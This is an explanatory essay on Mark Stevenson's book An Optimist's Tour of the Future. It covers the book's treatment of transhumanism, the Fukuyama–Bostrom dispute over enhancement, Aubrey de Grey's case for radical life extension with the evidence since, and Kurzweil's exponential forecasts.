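# Mark Stevenson on transhumanists and radical life extension in An Optimist's Tour of the Future

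## Why the book begins with transhumanists at Oxford

*An Optimist's Tour of the Future* is a popular science book by the British writer and comedian Mark Stevenson, published in Britain in January 2011 and in the United States a month later. Stevenson travelled the world to interview scientists, inventors and other people whose work might shape the coming century. On a podcast that accompanied Technology Liberation Front's *Mark Stevenson on his tour of the future* (2011), he called the book a travelogue about science for non-scientists. His first stop was Oxford, where he went to discuss transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind. This account of the book's contents draws on interviews with Stevenson, a library catalogue's chapter list, the publisher's description and reviews.

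Stevenson, born in 1971, came to science writing after several other careers. He has an honours degree in technology and, according to a profile in the New Statesman (2011), was in a pop band that was big in Chile and worked as a cryptography expert. In Forces of Geek's *A Conversation with Mark Stevenson*, he recalls setting up an IT marketing agency and realising that he hated it. He once told a man at Microsoft that he hadn't understood a word of the man's presentation, and the man replied that he didn't understand it either. Stevenson took up stand-up comedy partly to learn how to explain things to anybody. At his first gig he told jokes about Einstein to thirty hard-drinking East Londoners.

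The book starts from Stevenson's thoughts about his own death. According to Earthbound Report's *An Optimist's Tour of the Future, by Mark Stevenson* (2011), he had read a newspaper report that gave him a very good chance of living to a hundred, and he wondered what those years might hold. The Marginalian's *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* (2011) says he set off after "a stark confrontation with his own mortality". Stuart Kelly's *Book Review of An Optimist's Tour of the Future* (2011), in the Scotsman, refers more drily to "mid-life-ish musings".

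Explaining himself to Forces of Geek, Stevenson says that too few people engage with important new knowledge and that the public story about the future has become relentlessly gloomy. He does not mention mortality there. These reasons fit well enough with his concern about mortality, since a man approaching forty who may live to a hundred has sixty years of that future ahead of him. He qualified his optimism, telling The Bookbag (2011), "I'm not saying the future will be better, I'm saying it could be."

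Transhumanism takes up a small share of Stevenson's *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* (2011), but it comes first. The catalogue entry for the American edition lists sixteen chapters in four parts. The first part, "Man", has three chapters, and reviewers place transhumanism and biotechnology there. "Machine" has five, which run from robots and artificial intelligence through nanotechnology and spaceflight to the internet. "Mother Earth" has five on climate, energy and farming. In the last three, headed "Me", Stevenson tries to make sense of what he saw on his journey, which by his own count covered more than 60,000 miles on four continents and took in over thirty "geniuses" and four robots. Chemistry World, reviewing the British paperback, gives the final part as "re-boot".

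### The terms of the debate

The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism" in a 1951 article, and the modern movement took shape around 1990. Its practical aim is human enhancement, the use of medicine or technology to raise a healthy person's capacities rather than treat illness. Enhancement and treatment can overlap, because a drug that restores a failing memory may also sharpen a good one. The most ambitious proposed enhancement is radical life extension, which would lengthen healthy human life far beyond the present maximum of about 120 years.

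A posthuman is a being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Transhumanists disagree about whether such a being would still be one of us. The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner sets out the two main positions in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*. For the futurist FM-2030, the posthuman no longer belongs to the human species. FM-2030, who was born F. M. Esfandiary and died in 2000, chose his name partly because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. For Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, posthumans would remain human beings with unusual abilities. The difference matters to anyone who thinks that rights come with membership of the species.

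### The visit to Oxford

Stevenson went to the Future of Humanity Institute, a small research group in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. He told Forces of Geek that he started with transhumanism because the debate over it was a "car-crash" of science, technology, ethics and social policy. He wanted to disorientate himself so that he would learn the most by having to untangle everything.

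The transhumanist claim that people could live for thousands of years illustrates what he meant. It raises the biological question of whether anyone can slow or reverse ageing, the ethical question of whether people ought to want such lives, and the political question of who would get the treatment. A beginner who thinks about one of these soon runs into the others. Transhumanism therefore gave Stevenson a list of things to find out. He says that untangling them led him to researchers in genetics, synthetic biology, robotics, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, which is roughly the order of the book's first half.

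The institute was a sensible place to go for this. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter on its history, says that Bostrom founded it in 2005 with a small part of the more than £70 million that the IT entrepreneur James Martin had given the university. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and one of his first hires, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, came from the same online transhumanist circles. In its early years the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, but it also studied global catastrophes and what it would take to copy a human brain into a computer. In the early 2010s its researchers turned to the risks of artificial intelligence and largely wound down the enhancement work. Stevenson's book was on sale by January 2011, so he must have visited near the end of the period when enhancement was still the institute's main subject.

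Whom Stevenson met there is less certain. Profile Books, the book's British publisher, advertised a trip to Oxford "to meet Transhumanists (they intend to live forever)" but gave no names, and Stevenson gives none in his account to Forces of Geek. Bostrom and Sandberg both worked at the institute at the time, but that does not show that he met either of them.

Opening with transhumanism risked putting some readers off. The CleanTechies reviewer did not want to read about people living for thousands of years, and settled into the book only after Stevenson expressed his own doubts about the idea. Earthbound Report called the transhumanism chapter one of the book's red herrings, arguing that culture and politics hold technology back. That complaint is slightly odd, since Stevenson said he went to Oxford because of how technology collides with ethics and policy.

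The institute closed on 16 April 2024 after nineteen years, and its closing statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and called it an epitaph. The debate over transhumanism has continued. In March 2026 the *Journal of Posthuman Studies* accepted Ćirković's *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a book review that disputes any symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism.

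### "The world's most dangerous idea"

The first chapter's title, which the catalogue prints in quotation marks, echoes a dispute from 2004, the year before the institute opened. The magazine *Foreign Policy* had asked eight writers which idea, if people embraced it, would most threaten the welfare of humanity. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, then a member of the US President's Council on Bioethics, chose transhumanism. His two-page essay ran under the heading "The World's Most Dangerous Ideas", next to pieces on spreading democracy, religious intolerance and hating America. The singular "idea" in the chapter title comes from the title of Bostrom's reply, which ends in a question mark. The singular makes transhumanism seem more important than it was in the magazine, where it was one of eight nominations.

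The quarrel between the two men is a good example of the car-crash Stevenson had in mind, but it isn't evidence of what he thinks. He mentions neither man's argument in his interviews with Forces of Geek and The Bookbag, and the worries he expresses there, about very long lives and accidents with new technology, are his own.

Fukuyama (2004) argues in *Transhumanism* that much of ordinary biomedicine already leans toward transhumanism, though he grants that it is tempting to dismiss transhumanists as a cult. Mood-altering drugs, prenatal genetic screening and gene therapy can all enhance people as easily as heal them. He expects society to adopt enhancements gradually, through steps that each seem reasonable, without noticing the moral harm.

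His main argument about that cost concerns equality. The American Declaration of Independence held that all men are created equal, but in 1776 women and black people did not count. Over the next two centuries, advanced societies slowly and painfully came to accept that being human entitles a person to political and legal equality. Fukuyama argues that this acceptance rests on a belief that everyone shares a human essence, next to which differences of skin colour, beauty and even intelligence are trivial. Transhumanists propose to modify that essence. He asks what rights people will claim once they have made themselves superior, and what rights they will have compared with those left behind. He adds that if some people move ahead, others may have to follow, and that citizens of the poorest countries probably won't be able to, because the technology will be out of their reach.

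Fukuyama poses the crucial step in his argument as a question, and never shows that enhanced people would demand superior rights or that anybody would grant them. The historical record gives him reason to worry, since people who thought themselves superior usually demanded such rights and usually got them, but it is far from proof.

His second argument, which has had less attention, is that human traits come as a package. Without aggression, he says, we could not defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would not feel love. Changing one trait also changes the others, with results nobody can foresee.

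### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, answers the argument about equality by breaking it into three assumptions: that there is a unique human essence, that only individuals with it can have intrinsic value and deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. The conclusion follows only if all three hold.

Bostrom doubts the first, because the human gene pool is always changing and students of animal behaviour keep finding how close we are to the other great apes. But he sets these doubts aside and argues against the second, using the example of a visitor from outer space who has consciousness and moral agency just as we do. Surely we would not deny her moral status because she lacked a human essence. Excluding a person who had altered her own biology would be the same kind of mistake as excluding someone for her sex or skin colour. Nor does equality under the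 law require people to have equal abilities, which they have never had.

A defender of Fukuyama could reply that "essence" just means the capacity for moral agency, which the visitor also has. Bostrom says the third assumption then fails, because a longer life or a better memory does not take that capacity away. If the defender instead defines the essence narrowly, as something peculiar to our biology, it is no longer what gives a person rights.

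This reply works against the argument as Bostrom reconstructs it, but it is less clear that Fukuyama made that argument. Fukuyama wrote that equal rights rest on the *belief* in a shared essence, and a belief can support an institution whether or not it is true. On this reading, the danger is political. If engineered differences between people became large and obvious, the belief might weaken, and the habit of equal treatment with it. Bostrom shows that the enhanced and the unenhanced would deserve equal rights, but not that they would continue to receive them. He does write that there is no ground for assuming that such people "must undermine" centuries of legal and moral refinement, but Fukuyama had said only that equality "might be" the first victim. Both men appeal to the same history of widening rights, Fukuyama as a sign of how hard the line was to draw and Bostrom as a sign that people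 can redraw it.

Bostrom suggests that enhancement would, if anything, expand the reach of moral agency. But if agency earns people rights and some people come to have more of it, somebody will ask why they should not also have more rights. The obvious answer is that everyone above some threshold of agency counts the same, and Bostrom's remarks about equality under the law point that way. He does not work this out in his short reply, but refers readers to a longer paper from 2005. He also does not answer Fukuyama's second argument, about traits that come as a package, in the reply.

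Bostrom mostly agrees with his opponent on inequality. He accepts that discrimination could arise, either against enhanced people or in their favour, and that social justice is at stake. He proposes making enhancements as widely available and affordable as possible, with each person free to accept or refuse them. This is a decent aim, but he does not say who would pay. Free choice is also a weak protection against the pressure Fukuyama describes, because a person could legally refuse an enhancement and still lose a job to someone who took it.

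Sorgner, who is broadly sympathetic to transhumanism, tries to fill the gap with two comparisons. German health insurance covers standard vaccinations, which are a kind of enhancement, and it could cover other safe and useful enhancements in the same way. Mobile phones, which only business leaders could afford thirty years earlier, are now affordable for almost everyone in Western society. On pressure to conform, he points out that students today have to write their papers on computers and hardly ever wish otherwise.

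The first comparison is better, but it assumes a working system of public or compulsory insurance, which the poorest countries tend to lack. The second is stronger than Sorgner claims, since cheap phones have spread well beyond the West. Still, a phone is ready to use when it leaves the factory, whereas gene therapy needs a hospital and trained staff. Thirty years is also a long wait for a treatment that a person has to receive in childhood. And falling prices don't address advantages that depend on other people not having them, such as extra height.

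## Aubrey de Grey's case for very long lives, and Stevenson's doubts

Kelly noticed that Stevenson particularly emphasises life extension when he discusses transhumanism. Reviewers name Aubrey de Grey as its advocate, a British theorist of ageing who thinks people could live for a thousand years. Lewis (2011), in *The optimism of Mark Stevenson*, lists de Grey among the often eccentric people whose stories the book relies on. She then writes that Stevenson "also met" the Columbia professor Klaus Lackner, which implies that he had met de Grey.

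De Grey is an awkward fit for a chapter on transhumanism. According to VICE's *Meet Aubrey de Grey, the Researcher Who Wants to Cure Old Age*, he dislikes the label and considers himself a "simple medical researcher". He also objects to the word "immortality", because an infection or a shotgun could still kill a person who did not age. Love (2018), in *Aubrey de Grey is working to cure aging*, writes that de Grey would rather people thought about never getting sick again.

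De Grey trained as a computer scientist and taught himself biology. Cambridge gave him a doctorate in 2000 for a book on mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. MIT Technology Review's *Do You Want to Live Forever?* (2005) calls him brilliant in its subheading but raises the question of whether he is nuts. Finkel (2010), in *Life Begins at 140*, a GQ profile published the year before Stevenson's book, found that he infuriated many of his peers, some of whom thought that even calling him a gerontologist tainted the profession.

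### Seven kinds of damage

De Grey calls his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), and he set it out at length with Michael Rae in *Ending Aging* (2007). It is based on the idea that people age because metabolism, the chemistry that keeps the body alive, has side effects that slowly damage cells and the material between them. The body tolerates this damage for decades, but past some level it no longer can, and the diseases of old age follow.

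Doctors mostly treat those diseases once they appear, when the damage is already extensive and still growing. Many biologists of ageing would prefer to adjust metabolism so that it does less harm. De Grey thinks this is too hard, because nobody fully understands metabolism and changing one pathway disturbs others. He proposes to leave metabolism alone and periodically repair the damage. His favourite comparison is with vintage cars, which still run after a century because their owners keep replacing the parts.

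In de Grey's account, repair only has to keep damage below the level that causes disease. It could also help people who are already old, whereas a treatment that only slowed new damage would leave existing damage in place. He sorts the damage into seven kinds, each with its own repair.

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells die and the body fails to replace them | Add stem cells, or signals that make existing cells divide |
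| Mutations in the cell nucleus cause cancer | Delete the genes that let tumours keep dividing, and restock the stem cells |
| Mutations build up in the mitochondria | Put backup copies of the mitochondrial genes in the nucleus |
| Worn-out "senescent" cells refuse to die and inflame their neighbours | Kill them with drugs or the immune system |
| Sugars bind proteins together and stiffen the arteries | Break the bonds with drugs |
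| Waste collects inside cells | Supply enzymes, some of them from soil bacteria, that digest it |
| Waste collects between cells, like the amyloid in Alzheimer's disease | Use vaccines or antibodies to make the immune system clear it |

The proposals vary greatly in how drastic they are. The mitochondrial one has a precedent in evolution, which has already moved most mitochondrial genes into the nucleus, leaving only thirteen protein-coding genes behind. The cancer one has no precedent in nature and is hard to call a repair. Every time a cell divides, the caps on its chromosomes shrink, and a tumour has to rebuild them to keep growing. De Grey would remove the genes for rebuilding them from all the body's dividing tissues. Healthy stem cells would then run out too, so doctors would have to replace them about once a decade.

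De Grey argues that the list is complete because biologists have found no new kind of damage since the early 1980s. But each entry covers many separate problems. "Cells die", for example, includes the death of neurons. The adult brain hardly ever replaces neurons, and a new one would lack the connections that stored part of a memory in the old one.

In 2005, twenty-eight gerontologists objected in *EMBO Reports* that none of these treatments had ever lengthened the life of any organism. A few months earlier, MIT's magazine had offered a prize to any biologist who could show that the plan was too wrong to deserve learned debate. The Optimist Daily reports that none of the five entries convinced the jury. This was a low bar for de Grey, since an idea can deserve debate and still be false.

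The same profile cites two record-breaking groups of mice as evidence for de Grey's case. Mice usually live about two years. Some lived almost five after scientists switched off their growth hormone receptors, and others that ate less from middle age lived about three and a half. But both experiments changed metabolism, the approach de Grey had rejected as too difficult, and neither repaired any damage.

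### Longevity escape velocity

De Grey expects the first repairs to keep people alive long enough for better ones to be developed, but not for centuries. According to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025), he coined the phrase "longevity escape velocity" in 2004. It refers to the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes.

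Suppose a woman has 25 years left to live (the numbers here are invented). Each year she uses up one year, and medicine adds some time. If it adds 0.2 years annually, she loses 0.8 on balance, and her time runs out after 25 ÷ 0.8, or about 31 years. If it adds 1.2, she gains 0.2 each year. After fifty years she has 35 years left, and she never runs out as long as the pace holds.

The fast pace can start later. If medicine adds 0.2 years annually for two decades and 1.2 after that, the woman has nine years left when the pace picks up, and her remaining time grows from then on. A man who had only 15 years left at the start dies in the nineteenth year, just too early to benefit. This is why de Grey thinks the first person to live to 1,000 may be only a little younger than the first to reach 150.

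Medicine has never come close to this pace. Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, notes that life expectancy in the best-performing country had risen by three months a year for 150 years. That is a quarter of the rate escape velocity requires. Even this comparison overstates how close medicine has come, because the figures measure life expectancy at birth and much of the early gain came from saving children.

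In a podcast on Podbean, de Grey gives humanity a 50/50 chance of reaching escape velocity within 12 to 15 years. He has often blamed slow progress on a lack of money. The Washington Examiner's *So You Want to Live Forever* put the annual budget of his SENS foundation at $4.5 million, and de Grey said that ten times the money would let it work three times as fast. If that ratio held, working nine times as fast would take a hundred times the money, so relying on funding alone to speed up progress looks expensive.

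The thousand-year figure comes from a separate calculation about accidents and other deaths unrelated to age, although Lewis credits it to de Grey's work on rodents. For people today, the yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years from about the age of thirty. If it starts at 1 in 1,000, it is above 1 in 6 by ninety. If repair stopped the doubling and the risk stayed at 1 in 1,000 forever, people would live on average another 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000, years.

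Lifespans would vary widely around the average. About one person in ten would die within the first century, half would be dead after 693 years, and 37 per cent would pass 1,000. The average also depends heavily on the assumed risk of death. De Grey has spoken of living for 5,000 years, which would need a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, roughly that of a British teenager. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that medicine can keep the risk constant as people age, which is the point in dispute.

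### What Stevenson made of it

Two reviewers disagree about how sceptical Stevenson was. Bryan Walker, in a review on CleanTechies, writes that Stevenson soon "shared his own doubts about extreme longevity". Chemistry World says that Stevenson "never meets an idea with scepticism", preferring to visit the person behind it, hear the case and make his own jokes.

Stevenson's own statements mostly support Walker. He told Forces of Geek that the book is clear about the downsides of nearly everything he encountered, and that wishful thinkers "get a bashing" in it. He thinks wishful thinkers do more harm than cynics, because their mix of denial and hope leads to apathy. An author promoting a book has good reason to call himself even-handed, so this is weak evidence on its own. But he had also told The Bookbag about his worries over very long lives.

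Chemistry World's reviewer may have been describing Stevenson's manners more than his opinions, since the same review mentions his warnings about disasters and misuse. Stevenson could easily have let de Grey make his case without arguing about cell biology and still have doubted whether anybody should want very long lives. That would suit a writer who, in a statement that The Marginalian prints, lets readers decide whether to feel optimistic or pessimistic and asks only that they know the options. Walker's description fits better on longevity, though he doesn't say whether the doubts were about the science or its consequences.

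### Would very long lives be good for everyone else?

Reviewers of the book raised three social objections of their own: overpopulation, the need for older generations to make room, and the likelihood that the rich would get the treatment first. Neither Walker nor Jeremy Williams, who reviewed the book for Earthbound Report, attributes these objections to Stevenson, and he doesn't mention them to Forces of Geek.

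Williams mentions overpopulation but sets it aside, recalling a Kurt Vonnegut story in which people live for hundreds of years until the whole world is one big city. When the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell suggested to de Grey that he must get asked about overpopulation a lot, he replied, "Just occasionally!"

His usual answer is that people who live longer can choose to have fewer children, and that nobody today should make that choice for them by withholding the medicine. There is some support for his view in current birth rates. About 132 million people are born each year into a population of just over eight billion, so if all deaths stopped, the population would grow by about 1.6 per cent a year, slower than in the 1960s.

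But De Grey's answer works only if people have fewer children, because otherwise this growth would not tail off. If nobody ever died and each couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and the total would never exceed twice the size of the first. With two children per couple, each generation would be as large as the last, and the population would grow without limit. The world average is still slightly above two, and a treatment that kept people young might also let them have children at ninety.

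Walker objects that generations need to pass and leave space for others to experience life. Physical space is the population problem again, but jobs, property and power also change hands when people die. There is evidence that this turnover matters in science. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died early, and found that outsiders then published about 8 per cent more in the dead scientists' fields. Money would be harder to dislodge. At 2 per cent annual growth above inflation, £1,000 becomes about £20 million in 500 years, and inheritance tax never falls due if the owner doesn't die.

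The best reply is that societies have better ways than death to make people give up jobs and wealth, such as term limits, compulsory retirement and wealth taxes. Nobody proposes to withhold heart surgery from a 70-year-old professor so that a younger one can have the post, and it is hard to see why a 170-year-old professor should be treated differently. This seems right about what people owe one another. It is less reassuring about dictators, because they ignore term limits and death does eventually remove them.

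The objection about access is the strongest of the three. Williams suspects that Donald Trump would be first in line, and Fukuyama worried in 2004 that enhancement would leave the poorest behind. The New Yorker reports that America's richest people already live a dozen years longer than its poorest. It also describes a network of investors who meet longevity scientists, fund experimental therapies and obtain them for their own use. The head of one startup told the magazine that the company works "in billionaires" rather than in mice.

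De Grey believes that the treatment will reach everyone. Wood (2025), in *Choose radical healthy longevity for all*, gives the best argument for this, although he doubts that it will happen by itself. Repairing damage early should cost less than treating several diseases at once for years, so a government would save money by paying for it. Economists call this saving a longevity dividend. Voters would also punish a government that refused to pay.

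Wood then explains why this could fail. In the United States, the inflation-adjusted price of the newest cancer pills rose sixfold over 14 years, and the price of insulin tripled over 11. Monopolies and patents can keep a drug expensive long after its invention, and governments do not always act in their citizens' interests. He concludes that supporters of life extension will have to campaign for public research money and fair access, which is more realistic than waiting for prices to fall.

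Escape velocity also makes delay much more harmful than with most new products. In the worked example, the woman had nine years left when the better treatments arrived. If she cannot afford them and medicine goes on adding only 0.2 years annually, she dies about eleven years later. If the price becomes affordable after fifteen years, that is too late for her, while her richer neighbour of the same age may live for centuries.

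### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have now tested some of de Grey's proposed repairs. In 2018 Ming Xu and colleagues gave very old mice two drugs that kill senescent cells, and the animals lived 36 per cent longer from that point than untreated ones. This answers the complaint gerontologists made in 2005, at least for one repair in one species. Antibodies against amyloid have reached patients. In a trial with 1,795 people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, lecanemab cleared much of the amyloid and slowed mental decline by 27 per cent over 18 months. But the patients continued to get worse, so either the treatment came too late or amyloid is only part of the problem.

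De Grey's theory predicts that several repairs together will extend life far more than one. He left SENS in 2021, and his new organisation, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, set out to test this in 1,000 middle-aged mice. Groups of mice received different combinations of the drug rapamycin, a drug against senescent cells, a gene therapy that rebuilds chromosome caps, and blood stem cells from young mice. The foundation wanted to add a year to both average and maximum lifespan by starting treatment at 18 months, but the study did not reach that target.

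Other combinations have done better. In 2025 Lisonia Gkioni and colleagues reported that rapamycin and the cancer drug trametinib together lengthened mouse lives by about 30 per cent, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for rapamycin alone and 5 to 10 per cent for trametinib alone. The same year, Cameron Kato and colleagues treated frail 25-month-old mice with the hormone oxytocin and a drug that blocks a signal linked to inflammation. Treated males lived 73 per cent longer from that point than untreated ones, which raised their median lifespan by 14 per cent, but females lived no longer. These drugs change the signals that cells respond to, so the results again support adjusting the body's chemistry over repairing it piece by piece.

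It is uncertain how much of this would apply to people. João Pedro de Magalhães, a biologist who studies ageing, says in an article from the University of Oxford that drugs have lengthened the lives of mice and similar species by 5 to 20 per cent and will probably have a smaller effect in humans. He expects such drugs to be widespread within twenty years, but expects radical life extension to take centuries at the current rate of progress.

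Much of the recent excitement has been about cellular reprogramming, which barely existed when de Grey drew up his list. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi showed that four genes could turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. A brief or partial dose of these genes seems to make a cell behave as if it were younger without erasing its identity. In 2020 a Harvard team used three of them to restore some sight to mice with glaucoma.

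In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the company Life Biosciences to try this in people with glaucoma or a stroke-like injury of the optic nerve. A virus carries the three genes into one eye, and the patient takes an antibiotic that switches them on. The first trial is small and mainly tests safety, because too much reprogramming causes tumours in mice. It may show that old human cells can recover lost function, but it won't show whether the treatment lengthens life.

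Demographers are much more doubtful about this century. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived people, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy rose by about six and a half years over that period, or roughly 0.22 years annually, close to the slow case in the worked example. The rise was also slowing. They concluded that, unless medicine can slow ageing itself, no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100.

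José Andrade and colleagues (2025) forecast the lifespans of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries, and found no birth year whose members would live to 100 on average. Average lifespan rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938, but by only two and a half to three and a half months with each later one. More than half of the slowdown arises because deaths before the age of five are now so rare that preventing more of them would add little to the average. That part of the slowdown is not evidence about whether medicine can help the old.

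De Grey can fairly reply that both forecasts project the effects of existing medicine, while he is talking about medicine that doesn't exist yet. But within his 12 to 15 years, researchers would have to invent most of the seven repairs, show that they work together in mice, and then test them in people, who take decades to grow old.

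## Genes, machines and Stevenson's wider view of technology

Several of de Grey's repairs would require doctors to add, delete or move genes inside a living person. The chapters after Stevenson's discussion of transhumanism cover biotechnology, which might make this possible. According to Earthbound Report, Stevenson met George Church, a Harvard geneticist, to talk about DNA. Forces of Geek describes Church as the man who launched the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map human DNA, but National Geographic's *George Church* describes him as one of the scientists who helped launch it.

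### Reading genes and changing them

A human genome contains about three billion letters of DNA. Reading them in order, which is called sequencing, cost about $7 million in 2007 and as little as $1,000 by 2014, according to National Geographic. The cost fell 7,000-fold in seven years. Computers that doubled in power every two years would have improved about elevenfold in the same time.

Stevenson had his own genome profiled, according to Profile Books' description of the book. Commercial profiles at the time usually covered only a small part of the genome, several hundred thousand letters at places where people often differ. The company then looked up which versions were more common among people with a given disease. The customer got a list of disease risks, which for most common diseases were close to everyone else's.

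To improve the odds, geneticists need DNA and health details from a great many people. Church's Personal Genome Project set out to publish the genomes and traits of 100,000 volunteers. The psychologist Steven Pinker was one of the first ten. In an essay quoted by Discover, he called it "the latest high-tech way to bare your soul".

Enhancing people requires changing their genes, not just reading them, however cheap reading becomes. In *The Augmented Human Being*, Church points out that genetically modified people already exist. He mentions children cured of blindness by gene therapy and adults whose blood cells resist HIV.

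Restoring a child's sight is plainly treatment, but HIV resistance is harder to classify. The virus usually enters immune cells using a protein on their surface called CCR5, and the few people who inherit two broken copies of its gene rarely catch HIV. In 2014 Pablo Tebas and colleagues reported taking immune cells from twelve patients with HIV, disabling the gene in some of the cells and putting them back. When some of the patients stopped taking their drugs, the altered cells died off more slowly than the others. The patients were still far from immune, since only a minority of each patient's cells carried the change. Church calls a person with HIV resistance "augmented" because most humans lack it. Disabling the gene is a treatment for someone who already has HIV but would be an enhancement for a healthy person.

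In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose CCR5 genes he had edited when they were embryos. One of them appears to have kept a working copy of the gene, so she ran the risk of unintended changes without getting protection against HIV. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

He had picked an easy target, because a single gene makes most of the difference. Loïc Yengo and colleagues (2022) found about 12,000 genetic variants associated with height, nearly all with tiny effects. Anyone hoping to engineer a much more intelligent posthuman would presumably face a similar number. Many variants also affect several traits at once, which gives some support to Fukuyama's neglected argument that human traits come as a package.

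Treatment has moved faster. CRISPR, a tool that guides a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, was new in 2012. By the end of 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States had approved a CRISPR medicine for sickle-cell disease. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene edit they had designed in about six months for his mutation.

On CleanTechies, Walker quotes Stevenson's own verdict on biotechnology: "Give us the medicine. Save us from the weapons." This addresses treatment and misuse, but leaves open whether healthy people should alter their genes.

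### Robots, and a judgement from 2011

Profile Books says that Stevenson "confronts a robot with mood swings" in Boston. According to Earthbound Report, he discussed artificial intelligence with Cynthia Breazeal, an MIT engineer known for robots that respond to people socially. Her early robot Kismet shows how a machine can have moods. It had several numerical "drives", including one for company, that rose and fell in response to its surroundings and changed its facial expression. Kismet looked sad when it was bored, although its design did not require it to feel anything.

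A reader on Goodreads remembers another machine from the book, a program that worked out scientific laws from raw data. The description fits a program that Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell, a university Stevenson visited, published in 2009. It generated random equations, kept those that best matched measurements of swinging pendulums, and varied and recombined them until it found known laws of physics.

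These machines did not persuade Stevenson that people would soon be outclassed. Lewis prints a summary of Stevenson's travels that includes "two terrible conversations with computers", and Walker reports that the book gives reasons why we are "likely to remain the most intelligent machines on the planet".

That view was reasonable in 2011 but looks much less safe now. By late 2026 the best AI systems outperformed nearly everyone at advanced mathematics, and they often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Computers had also become better at conversation. Whether this makes them more intelligent than people depends on how much weight one gives to everything else that people do.

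### Kurzweil's doublings

Kelly says the interviews end with Ray Kurzweil, whom he calls the most famous futurologist. Kurzweil, an American inventor, expects humans to merge with their technology. Lewis says Kurzweil thinks we will become a new species, though Kurzweil himself tends to argue that we would still be human, because humans have always extended their reach.

The merger is supposed to happen in stages. Computing power keeps doubling until, in 2029, a machine can do whatever a person can. Tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels then connect its cells to outside computers, so that people do part of their thinking on machines. Only the machine part keeps doubling, so before long nearly all the thinking happens there. On the website of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil dates the "Singularity" to 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year will be a billion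 times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

His case depends on people being bad at imagining repeated doubling. In Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil* he compares thirty ordinary steps, which take him to 30, with thirty exponential ones, which take him to a billion. Someone who judged the process after ten doublings, starting from 1, would have seen it reach only 1,024, about a millionth of the final result.

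Computing has grown like this. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys had increased 75-quadrillionfold in 81 years, which is 56 doublings, or about one every 17 months. Critics reply that such growth cannot last. One argument, made in the StarTalk episode with the science writer Adam Becker, is that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, has already hit physical and economic limits. Kurzweil answers that the trend has continued through several changes of technology, from relays to single transistors to integrated circuits. This is a good record, but it does not guarantee that another replacement will arrive on time.

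Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is also a problem. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, explains that a singularity in mathematics is a point where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. An exponential curve has no such point. It keeps doubling but is finite at every date, so the curve itself gives no reason to choose 2045. Kurzweil chose a threshold, a billion times present human intelligence, and calculated when the curve would cross it.

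### Why medicine may not keep up

Even if computing power keeps doubling, medicine may not progress as quickly. David Wood, who argued for universal access to longevity treatments, discusses "Eroom's law" (Moore spelt backwards) on his dw2blog. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), who named the trend, found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, while computers improved enormously. Wood blames outdated regulation and testing, perverse incentives and institutional lethargy for holding technology back, though he remains an optimist.

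Part of the explanation is that computers speed up only some of the work. If a hypothetical drug took four years to design and eight to test, cutting the design time to nothing would still leave eight years of testing, so development would be only one and a half times as fast. The problem is worst for radical life extension, because people take so long to grow old. Researchers could save time by measuring signs of ageing in the blood, but they would first have to show that improving those signs makes people live longer.

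Kurzweil thinks the sceptics are making the old mistake of projecting in a straight line. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, he says he expects brain research to accelerate just as the genome project did. The genome is his best example, but that project involved reading information. Sequencing became 7,000 times cheaper in seven years, but the number of cures did not increase in proportion.

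Stevenson seems to have accepted Kurzweil's idea of exponential growth more readily than his prediction of where it leads. Walker reports that one of the book's closing resolutions is to embrace the exponential, and The Marginalian says that Stevenson wants readers to stop thinking about the future in straight lines. But according to Walker, Stevenson also reflects that growth this fast makes the shape of the future almost impossible to discern, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast that gives a specific year.

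### "A dumb tool"

Stevenson states his general view of technology most clearly in his conversation with Forces of Geek: "Technology is a dumb tool, it's how you use it that matters." He was answering a question about Twitter and smartphones, and added that people who find it all too much can turn it off.

This view lets Stevenson take transhumanists seriously without joining them. He can ask Church whether gene therapy works, and be impressed, while doubting that anyone should use it to live for a thousand years. He can also listen to people he thinks are wrong. He prefers cynics, who at least present a challenge, to wishful thinkers, and suggests treating the cynics as "critical friends".

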